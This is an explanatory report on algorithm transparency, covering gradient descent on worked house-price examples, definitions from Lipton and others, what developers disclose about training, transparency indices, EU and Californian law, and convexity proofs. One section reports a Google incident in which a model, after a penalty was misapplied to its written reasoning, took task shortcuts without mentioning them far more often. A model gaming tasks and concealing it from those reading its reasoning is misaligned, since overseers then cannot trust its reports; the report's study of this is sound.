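# Algorithm transparency: understanding how a supervised model was trained

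## What does it mean to understand how a model was trained?

Algorithm transparency is an understanding of the procedure that produced a machine-learning model, rather than of the finished model. The term comes from research on interpretability, the study of how people can understand such models, and applies chiefly to supervised learning. In supervised learning, a program uses examples that pair an input with the correct output to search for numbers, called parameters or weights, that bring the model's outputs as close as possible to the correct ones. Spam filters, credit-scoring systems and programs that look for tumours in scans are typically built this way. Understanding the search means knowing how the model's error changes with its parameters, whether the search settles on one set of parameters, and whether it could have settled on a different set.

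Mathematicians can prove much of what we need to know about how linear models are trained, but they mostly cannot do this for neural networks, the models behind most current AI systems. An explanation of a model has to include the history of the search for its parameters if successful searches can end at different parameters, but not if they must all end at the same ones.

### A model with one parameter

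Suppose an estate agency wants to predict the price of a house from its floor area. The work has three stages: infrastructure, training and testing.

Infrastructure is everything the developers choose before the search begins. They gather data, in this case three past sales: a house of 50 square metres that sold for 160,000 euros, one of 100 that sold for 280,000 and one of 150 that sold for 460,000. They pick the labels, meaning the answers that the model should reproduce; the price on the contract would be one choice and the asking price another. They pick the form of the model, for instance a straight line through zero:

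price = w × area

The price is in thousands of euros and the area in hundreds of square metres, and w is the only parameter. (*Linear Regression*, a chapter of the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, works through a fuller version with the age of the house as a second input.) The developers also need a loss, a number that measures the model's error on the data. A common one is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared gaps between the predicted and true price of each house. They also need an optimiser, which is the rule for changing w. Finally, they need to choose the optimiser's settings, called hyperparameters, and the hardware. Hardware matters for large models. Training can take a couple of seconds on one computer or months on thousands of machines, according to Partnership on AI's *ABOUT ML v0 Supplement ML Primer* (2021). At the end of this stage the developers have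 a dataset, a program and a list of settings, but no usable model.

Training is the search for w. For the three sales the loss works out as

L(w) = (7/6)(w − 300)² + 200

This is a parabola with its lowest point at w = 300, or 3,000 euros per square metre. The loss as a function of all the parameters is the error surface, often called the loss landscape. With one parameter, the surface is a curve. A second parameter, such as a base price that the model adds for every house, makes it a bowl. A network with a billion parameters has an error surface over a billion dimensions.

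For a straight line nobody has to search, because a formula gives the lowest point directly. Most models of interest have no such formula, as *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, and their developers fall back on gradient descent: they repeatedly move the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. In symbols:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t))

The term w(t) stands for the parameters after t steps. The gradient ∇L(w(t)) is the slope of the error surface at that point, and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For the three houses, the gradient is (7/3)(w − 300). A run that starts at w = 0 with a learning rate of 0.3 goes to 210, then 273, 291.9 and 297.6, and each step closes 70 per cent of the remaining distance to 300. With a learning rate of 0.9, the run overshoots to 630, swings back to −63 and then goes to 699. It never settles, even though the error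 surface is simple.

Computing the exact gradient requires a pass through the whole dataset, which takes a lot of computation when the dataset is large. Most developers therefore use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient at each step from a batch, a small random selection of examples. From w = 0 and with the learning rate back at 0.3, a batch containing only the smallest house moves w to 48. The middle house alone would move it to 168, and the largest to 414. Even at w = 300, where the full gradient is zero, a batch containing only the middle house moves w back to 288. The path w takes during training therefore depends partly on chance. Programs generate their random choices, such as the starting parameters and the order of the data, from a number called the random seed, and a developer who reuses the seed gets the same choices. Developers of large models also save checkpoints,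 which are copies of the model partway through the run. The log of loss values and the checkpoints, together with the code, data, settings and seeds, make up the training record.

In testing, the developers try the model on houses not used in training. If a house of 120 square metres sold for 390,000 euros, the model with w = 300 predicts 360,000 and misses by 30,000, a larger error than on any of the three training houses. Testing produces scores and a list of failures, and the developers often return to an earlier stage as a result. In *Practical guidance*, Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson have developers write a report on the model's shortfalls, which then guides repairs to the data. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, describe how researchers routinely change the settings and train again when a model does badly on the test, sometimes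 with a different form of model. A finished model is thus often the result of several runs, and the log of the last run covers only part of how the developers arrived at it.

Other sources divide the process differently. Packt's programming manual *Model training and evaluation* comes close to the division above, with initialisation (method, settings and random state), training and assessment. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a paper on errors in handling data, has data management, model learning and evaluation. Toreini, Aitken and colleagues (2020), in *Technologies for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, count six stages, three for the data and three for the model, including the model's actual use. Amershi and colleagues at Microsoft count nine, the last of which is monitoring the model after release. *An Empirical Study of Library Usage and Dependency in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2022) describes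 their scheme.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) distinguishes training, which fits the parameters under one fixed choice of settings, from development, which includes choosing the settings. This distinction matters more than the number of stages. A theorem about gradient descent, for example, concerns only training, so it doesn't explain why the developers chose a straight line or left out the age of the house.

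### Lipton's definition and its variants

Definitions usually start from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016). Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, complained that papers called models interpretable without an agreed definition, and distinguished three things that a claim of transparency could mean.

- Simulatability: a person can contemplate the entire model at once, and can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time.
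- Decomposability: each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning, as when one node of a decision tree stands for patients with high blood pressure.
- Algorithmic transparency: people understand the learning algorithm itself.

Lipton's example of algorithmic transparency is the linear model. Researchers know the shape of its error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, even on an unseen dataset. The proof requires certain conditions, for example that no input variable duplicates another. Deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lacks this transparency. Its heuristic optimisation procedures work well in practice, but Lipton wrote that "we don't understand how they work", and nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem.

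Lipton had a practical benefit in mind. An estate agency that refits its line every night on the latest sales, with no one watching, can rely on each run to find the best line for that night's data. The line may still predict poorly, since even the best straight line may not describe the housing market well.

The house model is transparent in all three of Lipton's senses, but larger linear models need not be. Nobody can step through a linear model with a million inputs, and Lipton argued that such a model may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Its weights can also be misleading, since the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs include signs of old age or immunodeficiency. The proof about training still holds in these cases, so users can find a model hard to understand even when its training is fully understood.

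Lipton conceded in an earlier KDnuggets essay, *The Myth of Model Interpretability*, that people outside the field seldom want this kind of understanding. They want to know what happens in the model, not how an algorithm picked it from all the possible models of its kind. They are right about the house model, because knowing how the algorithm searched would add nothing to the number 300. The concession is harder to accept for a model that could have come out differently, because someone denied a bank loan has some interest in whether a model from a second training run on the same data would have approved it.

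Later authors used the name for something different. Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* shortens it to "algorithm transparency" and, in the chapter *Scope of Interpretability*, explains it as knowledge of how the algorithm learns a model from data and what kinds of relationship it can pick up. This requires knowledge of the algorithm only, not of the data or the resulting model. The least squares method, which minimises squared error as in the house example, is highly transparent in this sense, and deep learning is less so. As an example of this knowledge, Molnar notes that image recognition networks learn to detect edges in their lowest layers. This is a much looser kind of knowledge than Lipton's. Researchers know about the edge detectors because they have looked inside many trained networks, and they could not have predicted them with certainty from the rule for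 gradient descent alone.

In *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, written for natural scientists, Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019) call a method transparent if its designer can both describe and motivate the processes that extract parameters from data. They distinguish the transparency of the model's form, of the design choices and of the algorithm, and treat each as a matter of degree. Kernel methods, which use functions that measure how similar two examples are, count as algorithmically transparent when their solution is the unique answer to a convex problem, one where any local minimum of the error is also the global minimum. Shortcuts such as early stopping or stochastic gradient descent reduce that transparency. They consider neural networks only partly transparent. The rule for stochastic gradient descent is easy to write down, but developers choose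 the learning rate and batch size largely by trial and error, and another researcher cannot easily reproduce the solution because the error surface has several local minima.

Under this version, unlike Lipton's, even a linear model can lose some transparency through the way its developers fit it. If the agency stops its run after two steps, it gets w = 273. To explain that number, one has to know the starting point, the learning rate and when the agency stopped, as well as the three sales.

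*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, a long survey of the field by Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), gives the account that departs furthest from Lipton's. It defines algorithmic transparency as the user's ability to follow how the model gets from an input to an output. It also discusses the error surface, claiming that people can reason about a linear model's surface and so can understand how the model will act in every situation, whereas a deep network's surface may be opaque. But this inference does not hold in general. The error surface bears on which parameters training will select. How a model with those parameters responds to a new house is a separate matter, though both happen to be easy to work out for a straight line.

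Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the three notions, and hold that every simulatable model is decomposable and algorithmically transparent as well. In their own sense of the words this is plausible. In Lipton's sense it is false, and a tiny network is enough to show it:

price = a × tanh(b × area)

A network that predicts a·tanh(bx) from an input x is simple enough to simulate with a pocket calculator, but nobody can prove that training it has a unique solution. The function tanh changes sign when its input does, so if both a and b change sign, the two changes cancel and every prediction stays the same. For any useful setting of a and b, there is therefore a second setting that does exactly as well.

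Some of the disagreement comes from the difference between knowing a rule and knowing what it will produce. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), a philosophical paper on AI in mathematics, calls neural network training algorithmically transparent because students routinely program the procedure themselves. Stein and Raidl call it opaque because even people with full access to it do not understand how the weights evolve. Both descriptions are accurate. Lipton's definition is about knowing what the rule will produce, and this report uses "transparent" in that sense from here on.

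### Shape, settling and uniqueness

In this sense, algorithm transparency means knowing the shape of the error surface, whether training converges, and whether the result is unique.

The parabola in the house example never curves downward. Mathematicians call such a surface convex. On a convex surface, every local minimum, where no nearby point is lower, is also a global minimum, where no point at all is lower. On other surfaces, a search can end in one valley while a deeper one lies elsewhere, and the slope nearby doesn't indicate whether a deeper valley exists.

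Training can fail to settle even when the loss has a good shape, as happened in the run with a learning rate of 0.9. For the three houses, any learning rate between 0 and 6/7 brings w to 300, and any larger one fails unless the run happens to start at 300. Anyone who says that training converged also needs to specify what converged, because the loss, the parameters and the predictions can behave differently. In stochastic training on one house at a time, with the learning rate held at 0.3, w keeps jumping around near 300 for as long as the run lasts. The average loss still levels off, so a developer who watched only the average would conclude that training had finished.

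Training can have more than one solution, and this matters more when the solutions make different predictions. The twin settings of the tanh network have different parameters but make the same predictions, so the difference does no harm to anyone who only uses the predictions. But two runs can also reach the same loss on the training data and produce models that disagree on new cases. For example, two flexible curves may fit the three sales equally well and give very different prices for a house of 300 square metres. The data and the loss then do not determine which model the agency gets, because the result also depends partly on the seed, the order of the examples or when someone stopped the run.

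### Language models and reinforcement learning

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, train on enormous quantities of text that nobody has to label. In pretraining, the long first phase of their training, the labels come from the text itself, so this is still a form of supervised learning. Given the words "the house has three", the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the word that actually follows, say "bedrooms", is the correct answer. (In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30. Developers average this loss over batches of text and lower it with some form of gradient descent, so the same questions about shape, settling and uniqueness apply.

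A supervised program minimises a loss on labelled answers. A reinforcement learner instead tries to maximise its cumulative reward, according to *Machine Learning*, a course at James Madison University, and must balance exploring new options against using what it has already learned. There is usually no fixed list of correct answers. The model acts, receives a reward or a penalty, and learns from the result, so changing its parameters also changes the examples it learns from next, whereas the three sales in the house example stay the same whatever the value of w.

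Lipton left reinforcement learning aside, and the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* says this was partly because supervised learning dominated real applications. That reason is weaker now, because chatbot developers commonly follow pretraining with reinforcement learning. An account of supervised training therefore covers a large part of how a chatbot was trained, but not all of it.

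### Transparency as disclosure

In law and public policy, "algorithmic transparency" usually means something else, namely openness towards the public about automated decisions. According to course slides from Carnegie Mellon University, users should know that an algorithm exists and how it works. The slides also connect transparency with human oversight, appeals and audits. De Laat (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Based on Machine Learning from Big Data*, asks whether such openness would restore organisations' accountability for decisions they base on machine learning, and weighs objections to full openness, including the loss of privacy when datasets become public. *Machine learning transparency*, part of the documentation for the software library PyKale, uses the narrower term "process transparency" for access to information about a system's design, development and deployment, as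 distinct from its logic.

Disclosure and understanding are each possible without the other. A city could publish the code, data and settings of a neural network that ranks applications for public housing, yet no one could prove how the ranking would look after another training run. A lender could keep its linear model entirely secret, although any statistics textbook explains how such a model is fitted. But the less anyone can prove about a training procedure in general, the more an explanation of the model depends on facts about the particular run. Outsiders have those facts only if the developer kept and released them.

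## Why do deployed models say so little about their training?

The estate agency hands over its finished price model as the number 300 and an instruction to multiply it by the floor area. The model doesn't include the three sales, the learning rate or the number of steps used in training. A deployed model with billions of parameters also reaches its users without its training record, for three reasons: nobody needs the record to run the model, developers never keep much of it, and they often withhold what they do keep.

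To run a neural network, a computer needs the weights and the inference code, which is the program that applies them to an input. Training requires much more, including the dataset, the loss, the gradients and the averages of past gradients that many optimisers store. Engineers leave all of this out of the finished model because it would take up memory and is not needed to run it. Researchers can infer some facts about training from the weights, but users of a hosted chatbot do not have the weights, because the model runs on the company's servers and sends back only text.

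Keeping a full record of training would also be expensive. A network with 70 billion parameters fills 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving it after every step of a 500,000-step run would take 70 petabytes. Developers therefore save checkpoints at intervals and often delete the older ones. They never write down other parts of the history. A team may try dozens of settings on small models before the main run, and the reason it dropped a dataset may survive only in somebody's memory. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a record no longer exists or the company is withholding it.

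### Reasons for withholding the record

In its technical report on GPT-4 (2023), OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and safety. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) report in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that companies often make these two arguments, but they think the models' risks outweigh both arguments.

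The commercial argument has some force, because a competitor with a full account of the data, settings and method can skip experiments that cost the first company a great deal of money. Smaller disclosures can help competitors too. Pachocki (2026) conceded in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing a single series of loss values gives OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

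Developers also have legal reasons to disclose little. A list of training texts can become evidence in a copyright suit, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) mentions that Anthropic paid 1.5 billion dollars to settle one such case. Text from the web also contains personal information, which a company would spread further by releasing its dataset. Disclosure carries security risks as well. Explaining how to train a model that is good at breaking into computers would help others build one without safeguards, and attackers who know which websites a developer collects text from can plant text there.

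These arguments are strong for the code and exact data mixture of a leading model, but weak for details a competitor would learn little from, such as the share of each language in the training text or the overlap between the training data and published tests. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues looked for 100 kinds of disclosure from ten companies. Each of 82 kinds was made by at least one company, but no single company made more than 54. Most of these disclosures were therefore acceptable to some company, though perhaps not to one in the lead.

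### What outsiders learn of each stage

Two audits measure what developers publish. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and colleagues started at Stanford University, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, based on each company's flagship foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others can build on). Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies in the third edition, dated December 2025. Thirty-four of the indicators cover the resources used to build the model, including 12 on how the company acquired its data, three on how it processed the data, five on the data's properties and nine on computing power.

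Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied 24 of these indicators, all related to pretraining, to 41 models or groups of models from 17 families. They included only models with downloadable weights, which excludes the flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. ChatGPT proposed the scores, and both authors checked every one against the developers' documents. The second author saw the existing scores while checking, so their agreement is less informative than it would have been if they had worked independently.

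Outsiders usually learn the outline of the infrastructure stage. All 41 entries described the stages of pretraining, and 37 stated its objective, or what the developers trained the model to do. Entries also commonly disclosed the amount of data, but its contents are much harder to find out. For some of the requirements, the table shows how many entries met each. "Open weights" means models released with little beyond their weights, and "open source" means those whose developers also released much of the code and data or enough information to reproduce them.

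| Requirement | Open weights (27 entries) | Open source (14 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the dataset | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 |
| Languages in the data | 2 | 0 |
| Subject areas in the data | 0 | 3 |
| Access to the training code | 0 | 14 |
| Overlap between training data and tests | 0 | 0 |

On average, the open-weight entries met 5.19 of the 24 requirements and the open-source entries met 16.07. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap follows from how they formed the groups, since access to code and data counts towards both the label and the score. More surprisingly, even developers who release their data seldom describe its languages and subject areas fully enough to meet the Index's requirements.

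The training stage is the least documented. Only two of the 41 entries gave an adequate figure for the computing power used in the final run, and only two gave the duration of development. Other reports gave processor hours without explaining how they were calculated or without separating pretraining from later stages. None of the 24 indicators covers loss curves, seeds or checkpoints, so a developer could in principle get a full score without disclosing whether the loss had levelled off when the run ended.

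Outsiders learn most about testing, because good scores help sell a model. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often say little about their test methods and give too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions may score well because it memorized the answers. Published scores also come from the end of development, so they don't show which earlier results led the developers to change the data and retrain.

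### Changes over time

The average score on the Index was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025, but these averages are a poor guide to the trend. In 2024, companies submitted their own reports for the first time, adding new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For 2025, the researchers changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website. They also added companies such as xAI, which scored 14, while IBM scored 95.

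Some companies did become more secretive, however. AI21 Labs, one of the three top scorers in 2025, reported in 2024 that training its model took 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, but gave no such figure in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, though the stricter indicators may explain part of these falls.

Islam and Zaman avoid most of this problem because they apply the same requirements to every release. They compared 24 pairs of neighbouring releases in ten families. The later release scored lower in eleven pairs, higher in six and the same in seven. In 28 cases, a later release met a requirement that its predecessor had not, and in 38 cases it failed one that its predecessor had met.

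A model's total score can rise or stay the same even when some disclosures are lost. Meta's report on the first Llama model named the data sources and gave the proportion of training text drawn from each. Reports on later versions have no equivalent list. Llama 3.1 still scored 8 to Llama 2's 6, mainly because Meta described its data processing in more detail. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3, from one of the most open families, both scored 17, but OLMo 3 added three disclosures and dropped three others, including the computing power used in the final training run.

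Islam and Zaman credited a new release with old information only when the developer stated that the information still applied, so a loss in their study does not mean that a company withdrew a document. The rule is strict but suits the purpose, because someone studying Llama 3.1 has no grounds to assume that it used the same data mixture as the first Llama.

### Legal duties to document training

The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the providers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation that covers training and testing. An annex lists the contents:

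- the training methods and the main design choices, with the reasons for them
- what the model is meant to optimise
- the type, origin and selection of the data
- the computing power, training time and energy consumption.

The public has no right to see this file. Providers must give it on request to the European Commission's AI Office and to national authorities, which must all protect trade secrets. Companies that build the model into their own products receive a separate, less detailed set of information. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights need not prepare either document unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

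Providers, including open-source ones, must publish a summary of the content used for training. The Commission issued a template for this summary in July 2025. Under the template, providers list, among other things, the large public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most text, generally the top 10 per cent. They do not have to list individual works.

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

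The United States has no comparable federal law. Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, how the data were processed, and whether they include copyrighted or personal material. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect at the same time, mainly concerns safety plans, risk assessments and incident reports, and doesn't require developers to describe the training run.

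Even the confidential European file is far from a complete training record, because the annex does not mention seeds, data order or checkpoints. A regulator could learn from it why a provider chose a method and what resources the run used, but could not retrace the run. There is also little sign that the European rules had made training more public by late 2025. Companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for such models scored slightly higher on the Index, but Wan and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to disclosures about how people may use the models. Confidential reporting may suit a regulator who needs to check a claim without informing competitors. However, Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) objects that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour confidential disclosure, which cannot replace public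 information as a basis for trust.

### OpenAI's loss series

In November 2026, OpenAI voluntarily published loss values for its base models (language models after pretraining and before any later training) since GPT-3.5. The values are given as log-perplexity, the same average negative logarithm that language models minimise in pretraining. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped that developers would use such values to set shared safety standards. Raschka (2026) called the release "great and rare transparency" in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*.

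GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model reached about 0.76 and began to produce major results in mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the models gave the correct next token therefore rose from 37 per cent to 40 and then 47 per cent.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated the trend in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the values and found a break in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and by about 0.156 a year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Every model was tested on the same text, which OpenAI had taken from its own code and kept out of training. The series is therefore decent evidence that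 OpenAI's base models have recently improved much faster at predicting code.

The chart shows very little about how OpenAI trained the models. Its numbers are test results, one for each finished base model, although people call them pretraining losses. They do not show how the loss moved during any run, whether it had levelled off at the end, or whether a second run would have reached the same value. The chart also has no information on compute, which Raschka would like to see on the horizontal axis.

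The measurements are also in doubt. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens mean fewer but harder guesses, which can raise the average loss of an equally good model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact of measurement. The post calls this doubtful but possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small.

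If the acceleration is real, its cause is unknown. AI may be speeding up research on pretraining, which Pachocki thinks could happen on a large scale as soon as 2027. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, gives a more mundane explanation in *gw's Shortform*: OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. Thirteen test results aren't enough to identify the cause, but the records of the runs would help a great deal, because they would show how much of each improvement came from more compute, different data or a new method.

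The series also leaves out everything after pretraining. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although they are almost three years apart. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of general capability. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that the capability of open-weight models grows about half as fast at a fixed log-perplexity as it does at the frontier, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models.

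Anthropic followed OpenAI within two weeks. Kaplan (2026) released the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, noting that developers rarely share such data and that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

### A misplaced penalty at Google

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) discloses an error in one of Google's training runs. The run included a penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of getting credit for a task without doing it properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the text it produces before answering. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites the incident as an example of why it does not penalise what models write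 in their reasoning.

The incident involved reinforcement learning, so the theory of supervised training does not directly apply. But the incident is a good test of how much outsiders could learn without a training record.

If Google had released the affected model without comment, evaluators who only read its reasoning would have found few admissions of shortcuts and might have concluded that it was unusually honest. More careful evaluators could have set tasks with a tempting shortcut, logged what the model did, compared this with what it wrote, and discovered that it often took shortcuts without saying so. But without the earlier figure of 11.2 per cent, they would not have known that the problem had grown during training.

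The evaluators would have had even more trouble finding the cause. A model might also leave shortcuts out of its reasoning because it had learned from examples with terse explanations, or because its developers rewarded short answers. Tests of the finished model might make one explanation more plausible than another, but to establish that a misplaced penalty was responsible, they would have needed the code that assigned the penalties or a second training run without the error for comparison.

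## When can training be proved to reach a single solution?

For some models, a proof shows in advance that every successful training run must reach the same solution, so a second run is unnecessary. The standard case is fitting a straight line, and three data points are enough to show how the proof works and what it depends on.

### A line through three points

Take the points (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 2) and the model y = wx + b. The house-price model had only a slope, w. This one also has an intercept, b, which is the prediction when x is zero. Half the mean squared error is a convenient loss:

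L(w, b) = (1/6)[(w + b − 1)² + (2w + b − 2)² + (3w + b − 2)²]

At the lowest point of this surface, the derivatives with respect to w and b are both zero, which gives two equations:

14w + 6b = 11

6w + 3b = 5

Their only solution is w = 1/2 and b = 2/3. The loss there is 1/36, or about 0.028. It is not zero because no straight line passes through all three points.

A point with zero slope could also be a peak or a saddle, so the proof also needs the curvature. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, has rows (14/3, 2) and (2, 1) here. Its eigenvalues, about 5.55 and 0.12, are the curvatures in the surface's steepest and shallowest directions. Both are positive, so the surface curves upward in every direction. Because the loss is quadratic, the Hessian is the same at every point, so the surface is a single bowl with only one minimum.

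The bowl is about seven times as long as it is wide. In the steep direction, w and b rise together and lift the whole line away from the data. In the shallow direction, w falls by 0.44 for every increase of 1 in b, so the line tilts around a point near x = 2.3, in the middle of the data, and the fit worsens only slowly.

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining error in each of these directions by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the curvature in that direction. The error shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1, so the steep direction limits the learning rate to less than 2/5.55, or about 0.36. This limit makes progress slow in the shallow direction. At a learning rate of 0.3, each step reduces the error in the steep direction by a third, but the error in the shallow direction by less than 4 per cent.

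Suppose a run starts at w = 0 and b = 0 with this learning rate. After 20 steps, the loss has fallen from 1.5 to 0.030, which is 99.8 per cent of the possible improvement, but b has only reached 0.49. A run that starts at w = 1 and b = 4/3 would have the same loss after 20 steps, but its b would be 0.85. If a developer stopped training then because the loss looked flat, the fitted line would still depend on the starting point, even though the problem has a unique solution.

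A simple remedy is to centre the data by subtracting the average x, which is 2, from every input. The inputs become −1, 0 and 1, and the two parameters no longer interact. The condition number, which is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, falls from about 46 to 1.5.

| | Original x | Centred x |
|---|---|---|
| Curvatures | 5.55 and 0.12 | 1 and 0.67 |
| Limit on the learning rate | 0.36 | 2 |
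| Best constant learning rate | 0.35 | 1.2 |
| Error left after each step at that rate | 96% | 20% |
| Steps to remove 99% of the error | 107 | 3 |

Both searches end at the same line.

### What convexity guarantees

In exact terms, a loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its surface never passes below the surface. For any two parameter settings u and v, and any t between 0 and 1,

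L(tu + (1 − t)v) ≤ tL(u) + (1 − t)L(v)

A convex surface can have a flat floor with many equally good solutions. Strong convexity rules this out by requiring the surface to curve upward in every direction by at least some fixed amount μ. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) states that a continuous, strongly convex function has exactly one minimum.

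Their theorems on gradient descent also need an upper limit on the curvature, here called β. If the loss is convex and has a minimum, and the learning rate is at most 1/β, then the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss after t steps is at most

|θ₀ − θ*|² / (2ηt)

where θ₀ is the starting point and θ* is any minimum. This guarantees only that the loss settles at its lowest value. For a strongly convex loss, the parameters provably settle too:

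|θₜ − θ*|² ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ |θ₀ − θ*|²

*Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (Weissmann, 2026) gives 2/(μ + β) as the best constant learning rate for this case. Each step then multiplies the distance to the solution by at most (κ − 1)/(κ + 1), where κ is the condition number. The percentages in the table come from this formula.

Stochastic gradient descent weakens these results, because random batches keep pushing the parameters off the solution. For a strongly convex loss and a small constant learning rate, Garrigos and Gower prove that the expected squared distance from the solution is at most

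(1 − ημ)ᵗ |θ₀ − θ*|² + 2ησ²/μ

The first term shrinks as training goes on, but the second remains because σ² measures how much the gradients of individual examples differ at the solution. For the three points, with one example per step and a learning rate of 0.03, the second term is about 0.15, and halving the learning rate halves it. To reach the solution itself, developers have to keep lowering the learning rate during the run, and the bound on the expected squared distance then falls only in proportion to 1/t.

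The one exception is when a single setting of the parameters fits every example perfectly. Each example's gradient is then zero at that setting, so σ² is zero and stochastic gradient descent can reach the minimum at a constant learning rate.

### Linear models with many solutions

The squared-error loss of a linear model is always convex. But Garrigos and Gower show that it is strongly convex only if no two parameter settings make the same predictions on all the training examples. Linear models often don't meet this condition.

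Suppose two departments both record x, and the dataset includes both columns. The model becomes

y = w₁x + w₂x + b

Only the sum of the two weights affects the predictions, so any pair that adds up to 1/2 is optimal, such as 1/4 and 1/4 or 100 and −99.5. The loss surface is now a valley with a level floor instead of a bowl. Gradient descent still converges, but the solution it reaches depends on the starting weights. The two weights have the same gradient, so the difference between them never changes during training. A run that starts with both at zero ends at 1/4 and 1/4, and one that starts at 1 and 0 ends at 3/4 and −1/4.

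The two models make identical predictions as long as both departments report the same number. If the second department stops reporting and the software fills its column with zeros, the first model has a slope of 1/4 and the second a slope of 3/4. Explaining the difference requires knowing the starting weights.

A model can also have many solutions because it has more parameters than examples. Even when the model is a straight line, these solutions can give different predictions on new data. If the only training example is the point (2, 2), every line through that point has a loss of zero. Gradient descent from w = 0 and b = 0 reaches w = 0.8 and b = 0.4, which predicts 2.8 at x = 3. A run that starts at w = 1 and b = 0 already fits the point, so it stays there and predicts 3.

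The solution reached from zero is special in one respect. Among all the solutions, it has the smallest sum of squared parameters. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, discusses this result for least squares and connects it with ridge regression, a method that adds a penalty on large parameters to the loss:

L(θ) + (α/2)|θ|²

For any positive α, the penalty makes a convex loss strongly convex, so there is only one solution. As α shrinks towards zero, that solution approaches the one gradient descent finds when it starts at zero. In the example with two departments, penalising the two weights makes them equal. With α = 0.1, each is about 0.23 rather than 0.25, because the penalty also pulls them towards zero. Ridge regression therefore removes the dependence on the starting point, but the fit is slightly worse and someone has to choose α.

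In practice, a problem with one solution can behave like a problem with many. Floor area and number of rooms are not duplicates, but they rise together, so the bottom of the valley slopes very slightly. It has one lowest point, but gradient descent may take so long to reach it that every realistic run stops somewhere else.

### Logistic regression

Logistic regression is a linear model for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It computes a weighted sum of the inputs, w·x, and turns it into a probability:

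p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·x))

The loss is the same average negative logarithm that language models minimise, and it is convex. Meng, Orvieto and colleagues explain in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes* (2024) that the loss has one finite minimum if no straight boundary separates the two classes and no input is redundant.

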